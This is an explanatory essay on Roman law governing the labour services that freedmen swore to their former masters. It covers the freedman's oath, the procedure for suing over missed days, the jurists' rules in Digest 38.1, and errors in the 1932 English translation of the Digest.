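# The Labor Services Roman Freedmen Swore to Their Former Masters, and the Praetor's Limits on Them

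## Freedmen, patrons and the Roman court

In Roman law, a freed slave could owe the former master work, usually a set number of days, called *operae* (services). A freedman (*libertus*) or freedwoman (*liberta*) took on this debt by an oath or a formal promise after becoming free, and the former master could sue for it. Most of the surviving evidence comes from Roman legal experts who wrote between the first century BC and the third century AD. They gave much attention to how far a former master could keep using the labour of a person he no longer owned.

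### From owner to patron

A slave was property, and Stagl's *Favor libertatis* treats the power to free a slave as simply one of the things an owner could do with his property. Freeing a slave, or manumission, could be done formally in three ways: a ceremony before a magistrate, with the touch of a rod; entry of the slave's name on the census list of citizens; or a clause in a will, such as "Stichus, my slave, shall be free". Stagl calls all three cumbersome, which may overstate the difficulty of the rod ceremony. *The Four Commentaries of Gaius on the Institutes of the Civil Law*, a textbook from the middle of the second century AD, reports that a magistrate on his way to the baths or the theatre could free a slave over thirty in the street.

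According to Gaius, a slave became a Roman citizen on being freed if he was over thirty, his owner held him by full Roman title, and the owner used one of the three formal methods. A slave who missed one of these conditions generally got a lesser grade of freedom. So a private person's decision could add a member to the citizen body.

Manumission ended ownership, but the former owner became the freedman's patron (*patronus*, or *patrona* for a woman). The freedman took the patron's family name, and the tie lasted for life. Some of the patron's rights passed to his children. Many Roman patrons and clients had chosen one another, but the freedman had no such choice, as Perry (2013) points out in *The Patron-Freedwoman Relationship in Roman Law*.

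A patron had three kinds of claim: to respect, to a share of the freedman's estate, and to services.

Respect (*obsequium*) is largely a modern umbrella term for several duties and prohibitions. The freedman could not bring criminal charges against his patron, give evidence against him, or sue him in a way that would disgrace him. He had to support a patron who fell into need, and put up with treatment that no freeborn citizen would have tolerated. The jurist Ulpian thought that a court should not listen to a man who was a slave yesterday and complains today of a scolding or a light blow, but that a patron who used whips or rods had gone too far. From AD 4 a patron could prosecute a freedman for ingratitude, and Perry notes that the penalties for serious or repeated offences went as far as re-enslavement.

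When a freedman died, his patron had a claim on the estate. In the late Republic this was commonly half, unless the freedman had left the property to his own children. Later legislation enlarged the claim on rich estates.

Services were different, because a patron had no right to them unless the freedman had promised them. According to the jurist Modestinus, a pupil of Ulpian, this was true even if the freedman had been working for his patron voluntarily for some time. Papinian held that a freedman whom the law had released from services still owed his patron respect.

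No one explicitly states why work was treated differently from respect and inheritance, but Perry offers a plausible reason. Respect resembled what children owed their parents, and the patron's place in the inheritance rules began as that of a substitute relative, but compulsory work for a former owner resembled slavery. If the freedman was to be a citizen, his labour had to come from some act of his own.

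Romans thought that a patron deserved something in return for freeing a slave. He had given up valuable property, and Ulpian, quoting the older jurist Servius, speaks of the enormous benefit of passing from slavery to citizenship. Modern historians disagree about the purpose of the arrangement. Some see it as a way to keep former slaves subordinate. Perry doubts this, partly because by the late Republic many freed people had freed slaves of their own and become patrons themselves. She follows other historians who see the patron as a kind of sponsor who gave a new citizen a place in society. The two readings are compatible, since a patron could sponsor a former slave and also exploit him.

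### Why a slave's promise was worthless in court

The obvious time for an owner to bargain for work after manumission was before he freed the slave, who wanted freedom and would have agreed to almost anything. But the owner could not sue on that agreement.

A slave had nothing of his own to pay with because, as Gaius says, whatever he acquired belonged to his master. Any formal promise he made, whether to his master or to anyone else, was also void. Freedom did not make the promise valid, so he could not be sued on it after he became a citizen.

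The jurists held that such a promise created a natural obligation, a debt that a decent person might honour but that no court would enforce against the slave. A free person who guaranteed a slave's debt was liable on it, even where the creditor was the slave's own master, which makes sense only if there was a debt to guarantee.

An owner could instead make freedom conditional. El Beheiri, in *The Recovery of an Undue Payment by a Manumitted Slave*, discusses a case in which a will freed a slave on condition that he paid ten to the heir. The master later freed him unconditionally in a second document, but the slave did not know this and paid anyway. The question was whether he could recover the money. A condition works well for a single payment, but it can secure labour only by keeping the labourer a slave until he has finished.

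A master had all the bargaining power before manumission, but only a promise made afterward was binding, and by then the freedman could refuse to make one. The freedman's oath (*iusiurandum liberti*), sworn after manumission, solved this problem. A freedman could also bind himself after manumission by an ordinary formal promise, the stipulation (*stipulatio*). Because this was the everyday way to create a debt in Rome, it is the easier example of how a court handled one.

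### A lawsuit over ten days

In an invented case set in Rome in about AD 60, Lucius Vettius frees Hermes, a copyist aged thirty-five, by the rod. The next day Vettius asks him, "Do you promise to give me ten days of services?" and Hermes answers, "I promise." This exchange is a stipulation, a spoken question and a matching answer, and Hermes, now free, owes Vettius ten days. If Vettius had asked for ten days and Hermes had promised five, the stipulation would have been void.

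Some months later Vettius calls for the days of work, and Hermes does not come. Hermes says that Vettius let him off over dinner, in exchange for finding another copyist.

Vettius now needs the praetor, the magistrate who controlled access to the civil courts. At the start of his year in office, the praetor published an edict stating the claims and defences he would allow. A claim that he allowed to go to trial was called an action (*actio*). *An Outline of Roman Civil Procedure* (Metzger 2013) explains that a litigant who could describe to the praetor an event that the edict covered knew in advance that he would get his action. The edict covered services, so Vettius can bring an action.

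Getting Hermes to court is Vettius's own job. The state sends nobody. If Hermes refuses to come and sends no one to answer for him, the praetor will give Vettius a further action, to punish the refusal. If they both turn up and the praetor runs out of time that day, Vettius can make Hermes promise to come back on the day after next. (Had Hermes wanted to sue Vettius, he would have needed the praetor's permission even to begin, because of the respect he owed.)

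Hermes did make the promise, and a conversation over dinner does not cancel a stipulation, so strictly he still owes the ten days. He needs a defence (*exceptio*), a plea that defeats an otherwise valid claim, and the praetor allows one for informal agreements not to sue. Most importantly for freedmen, the praetor could make a promise useless without declaring it void. He could refuse the action or allow a defence, and praetors did both with promises that left a freedman free in name only.

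The praetor leaves the dispute about the dinner to a judge. He and the parties settle a formula, a written instruction to the judge of a few dozen words. Simplified, it would run like this: if it appears that Hermes owes Vettius ten days of services, and if the two did not agree that Vettius would not claim them, order Hermes to pay Vettius what they are worth; otherwise, dismiss the claim. Once the parties accept the formula, it replaces Vettius's original claim, so he cannot start again if he loses.

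The judge is a private citizen. Vettius and Hermes pick him from an official list by striking out names in turn, with Hermes, the defendant, striking last. Metzger describes a trial largely free of legal rules, in which the parties' advocates argue, witnesses speak, and the judge decides. If the judge does not believe the story about the dinner and values a day of copying at four sesterces, he orders Hermes to pay forty.

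The judge cannot order Hermes to copy anything, because every judgment under this procedure was for money. Metzger cautiously suggests that Romans may have thought of a wrong as creating a debt, and adds that a court would have had trouble forcing anyone to perform in any case. A patron could therefore demand work, but a judge could award him only its price, which a freedman with savings might prefer to pay.

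If Hermes does not pay, Vettius has to bring a second action, on the judgment. Hermes can dispute it, but if he loses he may have to pay double, which is eighty. In the end the magistrate can put Vettius in possession of Hermes's goods and let him sell them.

Over the next two centuries this procedure was replaced by one in which a single official heard the whole case and could order things other than payment. Metzger thinks it unclear how quickly the change came. The later jurists lived through it but kept writing about services in the older language of edict, action and defence.

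### The jurists and the Digest

The jurists gave opinions on points of law and wrote books. They were not judges, and most were not advocates. Gaius says that where the authorised jurists all agreed, their view had the force of law, and where they disagreed, the judge could follow whichever view he liked. Seven jurists matter most for labor services.

| Jurist | When | Known for |
|---|---|---|
| Labeo | Under Augustus; died early in the first century AD | Independent opinions that later jurists kept quoting |
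| Sabinus | First half of the first century | A short work on civil law that became the basis for long commentaries |
| Celsus | Early second century | Defining law as the art of the good and the fair |
| Julian | Middle of the second century | Putting the praetor's edict into its final form for the emperor Hadrian |
| Papinian | About AD 200; killed in 212 | Terse answers to hard cases |
| Paul | Early third century | Commentaries on the edict and much else |
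| Ulpian | Early third century; killed in the 220s | The largest share of the surviving excerpts |

Almost none of the jurists' books survive whole. We have excerpts from them in the Digest, which the emperor Justinian issued in 533, some three hundred years after Ulpian's death. It has 9,139 texts by Stagl's count, and about a quarter of them touch on slavery. The section on services, Digest 38.1, has fifty-one. Each excerpt carries the jurist's name, the title of the work and the number of the book it came from. A reference such as 38.1.7.2 means book 38 of the Digest, title 1, excerpt 7, paragraph 2. Earlier jurists' views often survive only in later jurists' reports, so much of what we have from Labeo and Celsus on services comes through Ulpian or Pomponius.

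Justinian told the compilers of the Digest to cut what was superfluous, supply what was missing, and correct what was badly put, so that the new wording would look like the original author's. Metzger calls the treatment of old rules ruthless, and says that the compilers sometimes altered texts so clumsily that the earlier law is still visible. This criticism is mainly about procedure. In private law, which includes labor services, old and new rules more often appear side by side in the Digest.

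Scholars have sometimes attributed too many changes in the legal texts to Justinian's compilers. Fritz Pringsheim, for example, thought that the principle of deciding doubtful cases in favour of freedom was a sixth-century insertion. Stagl answers him well with a passage from Gaius's textbook, which survives in a separate manuscript that the compilers never edited. The same textbook describes the freedman's oath, so our evidence that the institution existed does not depend on the Digest, although most of the detail does.

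The freely available English translation of the *Digest* is by Samuel Parsons Scott, an independent American scholar, and was published in 1932, after his death, as *The Digest or Pandects*. Kearley (2014), in *The Enigma of Samuel Parsons Scott*, records that critics strongly attacked the translation but that people have continued to use it. Scott did not work from the best Latin text. For *The Code of Justinian*, another part of the same project, he used editions published in Amsterdam in 1663 and Leipzig in 1872. Kearley also quotes a review by the Roman law scholar W. W. Buckland, who found the English pleasant and Scott's Latin adequate, but said that "much more was needed".

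The 1932 translation's loose wording can change the meaning of the law. In Digest 38.2.1, Ulpian describes an old bargain under which the patron became a partner in the freedman's property if the freedman failed in a certain duty. The 1932 version translates this duty as "perform services", but the Latin word is *obsequium*, which Perry renders as respect. A reader who had only the 1932 version would conclude that the penalty was for failing to work, when it was for failing to show respect, which the freedman owed whether or not he had promised any work. When a point depends on a single word, it needs checking against the Latin or a later translation, such as the one Alan Watson edited.

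## The oath that created the debt

The clearest explanation of the freedman's oath is a few lines by Venuleius, a second-century jurist, in Digest 40.12.44. He reports that lawyers had once doubted whether a slave's oath to his master created a debt, or whether he had to swear as a freedman. Venuleius thinks that a man could bind himself only once he was free. The 1932 translation gets this passage wrong too. Its wording, that a freed slave "cannot be bound to a greater extent than a freeman", sounds like a limit on how much he could owe, but the Latin is about when he could bind himself.

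Venuleius says that owners responded by making slaves swear before manumission, so that religion would compel them to swear again once they were their own masters. The freedman was to swear or promise immediately after manumission.

### One oath for the gods and one for the court

In the invented case of the ten days, the patron Vettius asked Hermes for a promise the day after freeing him. Hermes agreed, but he could have refused. A more careful owner would have had Hermes swear by Jupiter, on the evening before the ceremony, to give him ten days of services. No court would ever have enforced that oath, because Hermes was still a slave, but he would have had Jupiter to fear if he broke it. The next morning, as soon as the magistrate had declared Hermes free, the owner would have asked him to swear the same thing again. Hermes would then have owed the ten days in law, and the owner could have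 sued for them.

The first oath served only to get the slave to swear the second. It was odd for the law of services to rely on this, since Roman courts otherwise ignored broken private oaths. The owner had only the slave's conscience to rely on between the two oaths.

When Venuleius lets the freedman "swear or promise", "promise" means a stipulation, which would do as well as a second oath. Nicosia (2013), in *Promissio iurata liberti?* ("The freedman's sworn promise?"), questions the label that Italian textbooks commonly give to the freedman's act. Nicosia points out that no ancient source uses the phrase and argues that it confuses two different acts, because a stipulation needs both parties to speak, but a freedman swears alone. Nicosia collects dozens of passages in which the jurists use "swear" for the oath and "promise" for the stipulation, often side by side as alternatives.

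The difference may have mattered in practice. Celsus imagined a freedman who has two patrons and either swears to them or makes his promise to a slave they own in common. A slave could take a stipulation on his owner's behalf, but Nicosia infers that he could not receive an oath that way. The inference is plausible, though it rests on very few texts.

Gaius discusses the oath in a short digression from his account of the stipulation, where he turns to debts that arise when only one person speaks. One of his examples is the declaration of a dowry, in which a bride, or someone who owed her money, stated what the husband would get. The other is the freedman's oath, which Gaius says is the only oath that creates a debt in Roman law. He adds that the laws of other states might differ.

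The manuscript of Gaius is missing somewhat more than three lines at the start of the passage on the oath, where he must have explained who swears and to whom. Editors know what the lines said from the Epitome of Gaius, a late abridgement, in which a freedman swears to give his patron a gift, a present or services. The 1932 translation prints this as if it were Gaius's own text. The supplement is reasonably safe, because Gaius mentions the services of freedmen as a debt "contracted by oath" in a surviving passage a little earlier.

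The Epitome describes the freedman who swears as promising, which is looser language than Nicosia's distinction allows. But the Epitome is much later than the jurists she quotes, so it is only weak evidence against her account of their usage. It also adds that the sanctity of the oath binds freedmen more than the formal words do, whereas Gaius classed the oath with the stipulation among debts created by words.

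### Who could swear, and when

According to Ulpian in Digest 38.1.7, the oath was binding only if a freedman swore it after manumission and on account of his freedom. The freedman could swear to give services, a gift or a present, and the services could be of any kind that a patron might properly and lawfully impose.

The jurists insisted that the oath bound only freedmen. Paul considered a case in which someone who was not a freedman had sworn to give services and a friend had guaranteed the debt. The friend owed nothing, because the oath had created no debt at all. Even a slave's ordinary promise created enough of a debt to make a guarantor liable. Tryphoninus, a jurist of about AD 200, dealt with a closer case. A Roman father could release his son from his legal power by a procedure that involved a kind of manumission and gave the father some of a patron's rights. Yet Tryphoninus remarked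 that nobody had ever held that an oath bound such a son to his father as it bound a freedman to his patron.

The jurists were less strict about the requirement to swear on account of freedom. Ulpian discusses a patron who leaves his freedman a legacy on condition that he swears to give the patron's son ten on account of services. The freedman has been free for some time and swears because he wants the legacy. Celsus thought that the oath still bound him and that his reason for swearing hardly mattered, and Ulpian agreed. The requirement seems to have concerned what the debt was for rather than why the freedman swore.

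An oath sworn before the slave was freed created no debt. One testator wrote that his slave was to be free if he swore to give the testator's son Cornelius ten days of services. According to Paul, the slave met the condition and became free by swearing, but he owed Cornelius nothing because he was still a slave when he swore. Marcellus, a second-century jurist, discussed a will that freed a slave called Stichus if he promised ten to the heir or swore to give services. He reasoned that Stichus could gain his freedom by promising, because in some sense he had promised even though no obligation followed. Whoever drafted these clauses either misunderstood the law or expected the slave to swear again once free, though he did not have to.

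Venuleius says that a freedman had to swear immediately after manumission, but Ulpian says that the oath is equally binding if he swears some time later. Venuleius was probably describing what a sensible owner insisted on, since a freedman who had time to think might fear Jupiter less and refuse to swear. The law may instead have relaxed between the two jurists.

Children could swear the oath too. The patron usually had to wait until the child reached puberty to sue, but Ulpian let him sue earlier if the child already had a usable skill. His examples are a copyist, an accountant, an actor, and a *nomenclator*, an attendant who reminded his employer of people's names. Venuleius also allowed an action against a child who had been capable of taking an oath.

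This favored patrons. Gaius says that a child needed his guardian's authority to bind himself, and a freed child's guardian was normally his patron. Neither Ulpian nor Venuleius explains who protected the interests of a ten-year-old actor when he swore to work for his own guardian.

### When a freedman refused to swear again

A freedman who refused to swear again had offended a god but had not broken a contract, so his patron could not sue him. Under the rule of Modestinus, the patron gained no claim even if the freedman had worked for him voluntarily.

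One praetor had been much tougher, according to a story in Cicero's *Letters to Atticus* (translated in 1921). In late November 50 BC, Cicero landed at Brundisium on his way home from governing Cilicia and wrote to his friend Atticus, furious with two of his freedmen. One was a mere workman, from whom he had expected little. The other, Chrysippus, had some education, and had deserted Cicero's son without telling Cicero. Cicero wrote that he could put up with the embezzlement but not the desertion. He therefore followed the example of Drusus, who as praetor had dealt with a man who refused the oath after manumission, and denied that he had ever freed the two men.

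The translator Shuckburgh, in a note to *Cicero's Letters to Atticus, Book 7*, identifies this praetor as Marcus Livius Drusus, who became consul late in the second century BC. That would make the ruling more than sixty years old when Cicero wrote. Cicero knew of it only by hearsay, since he writes *ut ferunt*, "as they say". He does not report what Drusus decided, but the comparison makes sense only if Drusus treated the man as still a slave.

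In the 1921 translation, the man "refused to take the oaths he had promised", and in Shuckburgh's note the slave promises to take an oath later. In the Latin, the man, once free, would not swear *eadem*, "the same things". This fits a single oath sworn twice, first as a slave and then as a freedman. If the story is true, owners were already using both steps in the second century BC. Nicosia takes the doubt Venuleius mentions as a sign that the slave's oath had apparently once been enough on its own. In that case the change came before Drusus, or at least before lawyers had stopped arguing about it.

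Cicero was stretching the precedent, since nothing in the letter suggests that his freedmen had refused an oath. Perhaps for that reason he added a second argument, that nobody had been present who could properly claim their freedom. In manumission by the rod, a third person asserted that the slave was free, the owner did not object, and the magistrate ruled that the slave was free. As governor, Cicero had been both owner and magistrate, so he could say that he had never given the ruling. He asked Atticus for his opinion and offered to abide by it.

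He probably did not go through with it. Cicero trusted Chrysippus again by 48 BC, according to Smith's *A Dictionary of Greek and Roman biography and mythology*.

Shuckburgh thought it was still an open question in Cicero's day whether a freedman who refused the oath could be returned to slavery, and added that a man whose owner had freed him privately, without the rod, was in a weaker position. By the time of the later jurists, a freedman apparently could not be re-enslaved for refusing. Digest 38.1 contains no such penalty, and Venuleius mentions only religion as compelling a freedman to swear again, though he had good reason to mention re-enslavement if a magistrate could order it. This is an argument from silence, but a rule of Modestinus supports it. He treats a freedman who has promised nothing as owing no services, and does not suggest that the man could lose his freedom.

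### People whom the owner had to free

Some owners had no choice about freeing a slave, and the jurists did not let them charge for it.

The most common case was probably the trust (*fideicommissum*), a request in a will that the heir was legally bound to carry out. A testator could use it to ask his heir to free a particular slave. The heir then owned the slave for a while, freed him, and became his patron. The emperor Hadrian ruled that nobody could claim services from a person freed in this way, and later emperors repeated the ruling.

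Papinian applied this rule to a testator who had tried to avoid it. In his will, the testator asked his heir to free a slave called Cerdo on condition that Cerdo promise the heir services. (In the 1932 translation, the name is wrongly rendered as "a mechanic of a low order".) Papinian held that Cerdo did not have to make the promise, and that if he did, the heir could not sue him for the services. A man who gave freedom through a trust could not change public law by adding a clause to his will.

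A buyer could be in the same position as an heir. Owners sometimes sold a slave on condition that the buyer free him, and under a law of Marcus Aurelius the slave could become free even if the buyer did nothing. Ulpian says any services imposed on such a freedman had no effect.

Marcus had also allowed someone to take over an estate at risk of collapse in order to save the dead owner's grants of freedom. Ulpian did not allow services here either, even where the people freed became the freedmen of the person who had taken over the estate. His reason, which also applies to the heir and the buyer, was that these people did not become freedmen in the same way as slaves whom an owner frees voluntarily.

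An owner earned the right to ask for services by choosing to free a slave he could have kept. The heir and the buyer had no claim because the freedom was not their gift, even though both had owned the slave and had freed him, or should have. If services had been compensation for lost property, both would have had as good a claim as anyone, and the buyer a better one than most, since he had paid for the slave.

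Only a freedman could swear the oath, so the patron had to have owned the person as a slave. He also had to have freed him voluntarily. A father who released his son from paternal power did so by choice, but he got no services because he had never owned his son as a slave.

Ulpian says in Digest 38.2.3 that a buyer who had agreed to free a slave could still claim a patron's share of the freedman's estate, even against the terms of the freedman's will. So a buyer compelled to free a slave still became a patron and kept this claim, though he lost the right to services. An owner who had taken money to free a slave, however, lost the claim to the estate. The reasoning is similar, since he had already had his reward.

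A slave freed directly in a will also owed no labour. Koops (2020), in *The Practice of Manumission through Negotiated Conditions in Imperial Rome*, gives the example of Cronion, who belonged to the cavalryman Antonius Silvanus. In AD 142, in his winter camp at Alexandria, Silvanus made a will that freed Cronion if he had handled everything properly and handed it over to the heir or the agent. Silvanus's son, the heir, could expect very little from Cronion afterwards, and even had to pay the five per cent tax on the manumission out of the estate. Silvanus had freed Cronion by choice, but he died before Cronion could swear him an oath, and the son had given Cronion nothing.

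The protection for people freed under a trust had one exception. Valens, a second-century jurist, reports the view of an older jurist, Campanus, that the praetor should not allow anyone to impose a gift, a present or services on them. But if the freedman had let himself be bound when he knew that he could refuse, Campanus thought the praetor should not deny the action, because the freedman had made a present of his services.

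This is hard to reconcile with Papinian, who refused the heir an action even if Cerdo promised. Papinian may have rejected the exception, or he may have been thinking of a freedman who promised because the will told him to, and so did not know he could refuse. On the second reading, both jurists would protect a freedman who did not know his rights, and only Campanus considered one who did. The excerpt from Papinian is too short to show which reading is right.

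### How free was the second oath?

Campanus's test, whether the freedman knew he could refuse, is demanding by the standards of Roman contract law. No jurist applies it to the ordinary freedman. He too could refuse, but he had already sworn to a god, at the command of a man who owned him, and the purpose of that oath was to make him feel that he could not. The jurists had less reason to ask what he knew, because his patron had given him his freedom and the promise was not a gift.

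Nicosia says that the slave's oath put strong pressure on him to repeat it, and interprets the "necessity" Venuleius mentions as religious. The strength of this religious pressure must have varied from slave to slave. A devout man might have felt that he had no choice, but even a sceptical one faced other pressures, some of them worse.

One pressure on a freedman to swear the oath was his family. Koops reports that in the census returns from Roman Egypt, owners generally freed men between thirty and forty but did not usually free women who could still bear children. These returns mention only 118 slaves over three centuries, and conditions in Egypt may have been unusual. If the pattern was at all common, many newly freed men had a partner who still belonged to the patron, as did any children born to her in slavery. This put pressure on a man to swear even if the patron did not mention his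 family.

Koops also provides the best evidence on the other side. He thinks owners and slaves negotiated manumission, at least when the slaves were skilled and trusted. Cronion had access to his master's accounts, and the heir could not easily find out what was in the estate without him. Koops thinks the clause that freed Cronion was closer to "the winding-up of a partnership" than to the reward for faithful service that historians had taken it for. Cronion got his freedom in exchange for handing over the assets and a truthful account. A slave in that position had something to bargain with, and might have persuaded his owner to accept fewer days of services, or money instead. Koops finds that a price paid for freedom reduced what the patron could claim later.

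Koops cautions that his evidence is about a privileged group. Almost nothing is known about how owners freed farm slaves, or whether they freed many of them, and slaves who worked in the fields had no accounts to withhold.

Perry's suggestion that a citizen's labour had to come from some act of his own explains why the jurists wanted a second oath. But if the freedman swore "the same things" again, the second oath mostly repeated terms that he and his owner had settled while he was a slave. Any real bargaining happened then, when he could still offer good service or a truthful account in exchange for better terms but had no legal capacity to agree to anything.

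A freedman could still refuse to swear. The man in the story about Drusus refused, and the best the praetor could do was treat him as a slave again. Later jurists denied patrons even that remedy. They also said that the praetor should not enforce some promises freedmen had made, including those a patron had extracted by fear. But a freedman who swore in the ordinary way, to a patron who had freed him by choice, owed every day of work he had sworn to give.

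## Days of work: how they were counted, demanded and sued for

A service was one day's work, so a freedman who swore to give his patron ten services owed him ten days. Digest 38.1 opens with Paul's definition of services as *diurnum officium*, "a day's duty". The days were separate, and the patron chose when to use them. The 1932 translation, "daily labor", could wrongly suggest that the freedman came to work every morning.

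This definition comes from a booklet of short definitions that Paul may not have compiled. Guarino (1939), in *L. Pauli variarum lectionum liber singularis*, doubts that a jurist of Paul's standing would have compiled anything so elementary. He thinks law teachers compiled it after Paul's time from definitions in Paul's other works, and changed some of them. He makes a good case that the definitions of a shop manager and of a defence were changed, but the one on services is too short for him to judge. The doubt matters little here, because Pomponius and Ulpian also count services in whole days.

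### A whole day or nothing

The second-century jurist Pomponius considered a freedman who worked for six hours before noon and then stopped. The Romans divided daylight into twelve hours, so he had worked half a day. Pomponius held that he had discharged none of that day's duty, because he owed a whole day and could not fulfil it by the hour. Ulpian extended this into a general rule that nobody could promise, give, owe or claim part of a service.

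On a strict reading of Pomponius, a freedman who worked ten mornings still owed ten days. Pomponius does not say whether the patron had to pay him for the mornings.

No law fixed how many days a freedman owed. The oath or stipulation set the number, and the jurists' own examples run from ten to a thousand, which is nearly three years of work. A freedman could even leave the number to his patron. Celsus discussed a man who had sworn to give as many days as his patron thought fit, and held that the patron's figure counted only if it was fair. People who let someone else decide, he reasoned, do so because they expect a sensible decision, and not because they want to owe an unlimited amount. (In the 1932 translation the man swears to give "all the services that his patron may desire", which hides the fact that the argument was about how many.)

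### Duty services and craft services

The jurists distinguished two kinds of work. Duty services (*operae officiales*) were personal attendance and help. Perry notes that the jurists never defined them in detail, but the early third-century jurist Callistratus mentions living with the patron, travelling with him and looking after his business. Craft services (*operae fabriles*) were skilled or trade work, such as painting, copying or medicine, which people also bought and sold on the market.

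Ulpian explains in Digest 38.1.9 that duty services, such as keeping someone company, depend on who gives them and who receives them, so a freedman owes future days of this kind only to his patron. Craft services can be given by anyone to anyone. A patron could therefore send a freedman who was a painter to paint a neighbor's dining room, and the day would count toward what the freedman owed.

This distinction explains two opinions that seem to contradict each other. Pomponius discussed a freedman who swore, "I will give services to my patron or to Lucius Titius." If he had promised money in those words, he could have cleared the debt by paying Titius. But he could not clear a debt of services by working for Titius, because those were different services from the ones he owed his patron. Julian added that this held even if Titius was the patron's son. Yet Julian also held that a patron could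 stipulate for services to himself or to a certain Sempronius, and that working for Sempronius then cleared the debt. In that passage Julian was writing about painters and other craftsmen, whose work is much the same whoever receives it, whereas attendance on Titius does nothing for the patron.

The patron's own slave could take the stipulation for him, but according to Pomponius the slave could not ask, "Do you promise to give me your services?" He had to ask for them to be given to the patron, though for most debts he could have said "me."

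Ulpian held that craft services passed to the patron's heir but duty services did not, because craft services were much like a payment of money.

### Hiring a freedman out

A patron who did not need his freedman's work as a painter or actor on a given day could hire him out and keep the fee. But a statute barred patrons from taking money in place of services, so in Digest 38.1.25 Julian asks when hiring out a freedman counts as taking payment. He answers that it depends on the work and on the circumstances of the patron and the freedman.

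His first example is a leading stage performer whose patron has only modest means. The patron cannot put on shows, so he can use the performer's days only by hiring them out. Julian treats the patron as exacting the services, not as taking payment. He says the same of physicians, who often freed slaves trained in medicine and could use their work only by hiring it out. He thinks the rule could extend to other occupations.

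In Julian's view, a patron who could have used the work himself but preferred the fee was taking payment. But if the freedman had asked to be hired out, Julian again took the patron's side and regarded the money as the price of the services rather than as payment. He does not say why a freedman would ask. Perhaps the hirer's shop was closer to the freedman's home than the patron's house was.

A patron could also lend his freedman to friends. Julian held that an actor had to perform without pay at the entertainments of his patron's friends, and that a physician had to treat them without pay if the patron wished. He reasoned that a patron would otherwise have to keep giving parties or falling ill to use his freedman's services.

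Perry infers from the limits on hiring that the jurists saw services mainly as a way of serving a former owner, and only secondarily as a source of profit. That fits duty services very well, since only the patron could receive them, but it fits craft services less well. Under Julian's rules, a physician with five freed physicians could hire them all out and live on the fees if he had no other use for them. A rich patron with his own theatre had less freedom to hire out his freed performers than a poor patron without one.

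### Naming the day and suing for it

Suppose a freedman named Hermes owes Vettius ten days of duty services, and Vettius wants Hermes to accompany him to the country on 10 May.

Vettius cannot sue for the work until he names a day for it, even though Hermes has owed him ten days since making his promise. Under an ordinary stipulation with no date, the creditor could claim at once. Gaius says that services follow their own rule, whether or not the patron added the words "when I ask for them". He argues that giving services is simply performing a duty, and that it would be absurd to perform a duty on a day other than the one its recipient wants. No jurist in Digest 38.1 says how much notice the patron had to give.

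Once Vettius has named 10 May, that day is due. If Hermes comes and stays all day, he still owes nine days. If he stays at home, Vettius must wait until 11 May to go to the praetor. Ulpian explains in Digest 38.1.13 that the patron can sue only once the day has passed, that a day cannot pass before it is due, and that it is not due until the patron has named it.

By then Hermes can no longer give what Vettius is suing for, since 10 May is over. This was true of every action for services. It fits Ulpian's remark that services do not exist in the nature of things. Unlike a patron who was owed a horse, a patron who was owed a day's work had nothing to point to until the freedman had either worked that day or missed it.

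The praetor promised this action against freedwomen as well as freedmen. Judgments were for money, so the judge had to value the missed day. Alfenus, a jurist of the first century BC, was asked about a physician who kept his freedmen from practising so that he would have more patients himself. He answered that the judge should go by what the freedmen's work was worth, not by what the patron gained from keeping them idle. If Vettius lost an important lawsuit on 10 May because he had no companion, he could presumably still recover only the value of a day's attendance.

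The amounts were probably small. The only price for a day's work in Digest 38.1 comes from a penalty clause that set twenty sesterces for ten days. A patron would hardly have gone to court over one absence worth two sesterces. He could let the missed days add up and sue for them together, or rely on the freedman's fear of being sued.

Craft services fell due differently, according to Julian. If someone stipulated for a painter's services, the days were due from the date of the stipulation, without anyone having to name them. His reason is that a freedman has to serve at his patron's convenience, which one cannot say of a painter or a builder. The excerpt leaves unclear whether this rule covered freed painters. Julian may have meant painters who were not freedmen, because he contrasts their work with what "a patron requires from his freedman". If so, a freed painter still had to wait for his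 patron to name the day.

Even for a painter, the creditor could not sue until enough time had passed to do the work. Julian gives an example of a stipulation that is void because nobody can give a hundred days of work in one day: "Do you promise to give me a hundred days of your painting today?" The 1932 translation instead has a promise of "a hundred pictures which you have painted", which loses the point, since a painter could hand over a hundred finished pictures in one day.

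### Illness and guarantors

Suppose Vettius names five days in a row, 10 to 14 May, and Hermes works for two of them and then comes down with a fever. Ulpian asks whether a freedman is liable if he falls ill after the patron has named the day, when he is plainly not to blame. Julian assumes he is not liable. Pomponius goes further: the patron loses the days that had already begun to be due, so Hermes does not have to make up the three he missed. With two days worked and three cancelled by illness, he still owes five.

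A patron therefore bore the risk of illness on any day he had named, but apparently not on days he had yet to name. If Vettius had heard about the fever on 9 May, before he named any days, he could have waited until Hermes was well and still had all ten days of work.

A patron could protect himself against a freedman who refused to work by asking for a surety, or guarantor. Anyone could act as surety for a freedman who took the oath. Scaevola, a jurist of the later second century, held that the surety was liable if the freedman was in default, but that the surety could not be in default himself. The excerpt does not give his reason, which was probably that the patron could call only the freedman to work, so the surety had no day of his own to miss. The surety owed the value of the freedman's missed day. A freedman who was ill was not in default, so his surety should have owed nothing either.

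### Two patrons and one freedman

Two people who owned a slave together could free him together, and he then had two patrons. Celsus supposed that such a freedman promised a thousand days of work to a slave whom his patrons owned in common. He concluded that each patron could claim five hundred whole days, rather than half of each of the thousand days.

A freedman who owed two patrons a thousand days worked the same total whether each patron had five hundred full days or a thousand half-days. But with half-days, neither patron could have called him for a full day without the other's help, and under Pomponius's rule half a day's work did not discharge any of what he owed. Papinian also divided the labor by whole days when a single patron died and left several heirs.

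This left a problem with odd numbers. If a freedman owed eleven days to two patrons, each was owed five and one was left over. Under Ulpian's rule that nobody can owe or claim part of a day, it is hard to see how either patron could have recovered his half. Labeo had already solved this by holding that a patron could sue for part of a day, because the claim was always for a past day that the freedman could no longer give. The freedman could not usefully work half a day for each patron, but once he had missed the day, its value could easily be divided. If it was worth four sesterces, each patron could recover two. Labeo's view contradicts Ulpian's wording, but it works much better and follows from the rule that patrons sued only for missed days.

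Patrons who did not coordinate their demands caused more trouble. In Digest 38.1.23 Julian imagines a freedman who owes ten days of work, five to each of two patrons. The patrons live in different towns and both call him at once. If he works for one, the other can claim the value of the five days he missed, which at four sesterces a day would be twenty. Julian thought it harsh that a man who could have met his whole obligation by working should have to pay half in money because his patrons could not agree on dates, and he said that they should come to an agreement.

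He does not say what happened if they failed to. But in the same passage he considers patrons who purposely go to different provinces and call their freedman at the same time. He holds that the days are due but the freedman is not liable, because the patrons are to blame for the lost work, and he compares this to calling a man who is ill. He would probably have decided the case of the two towns the same way, though a freedman who could reach one of the towns had less of an excuse than a sick man.

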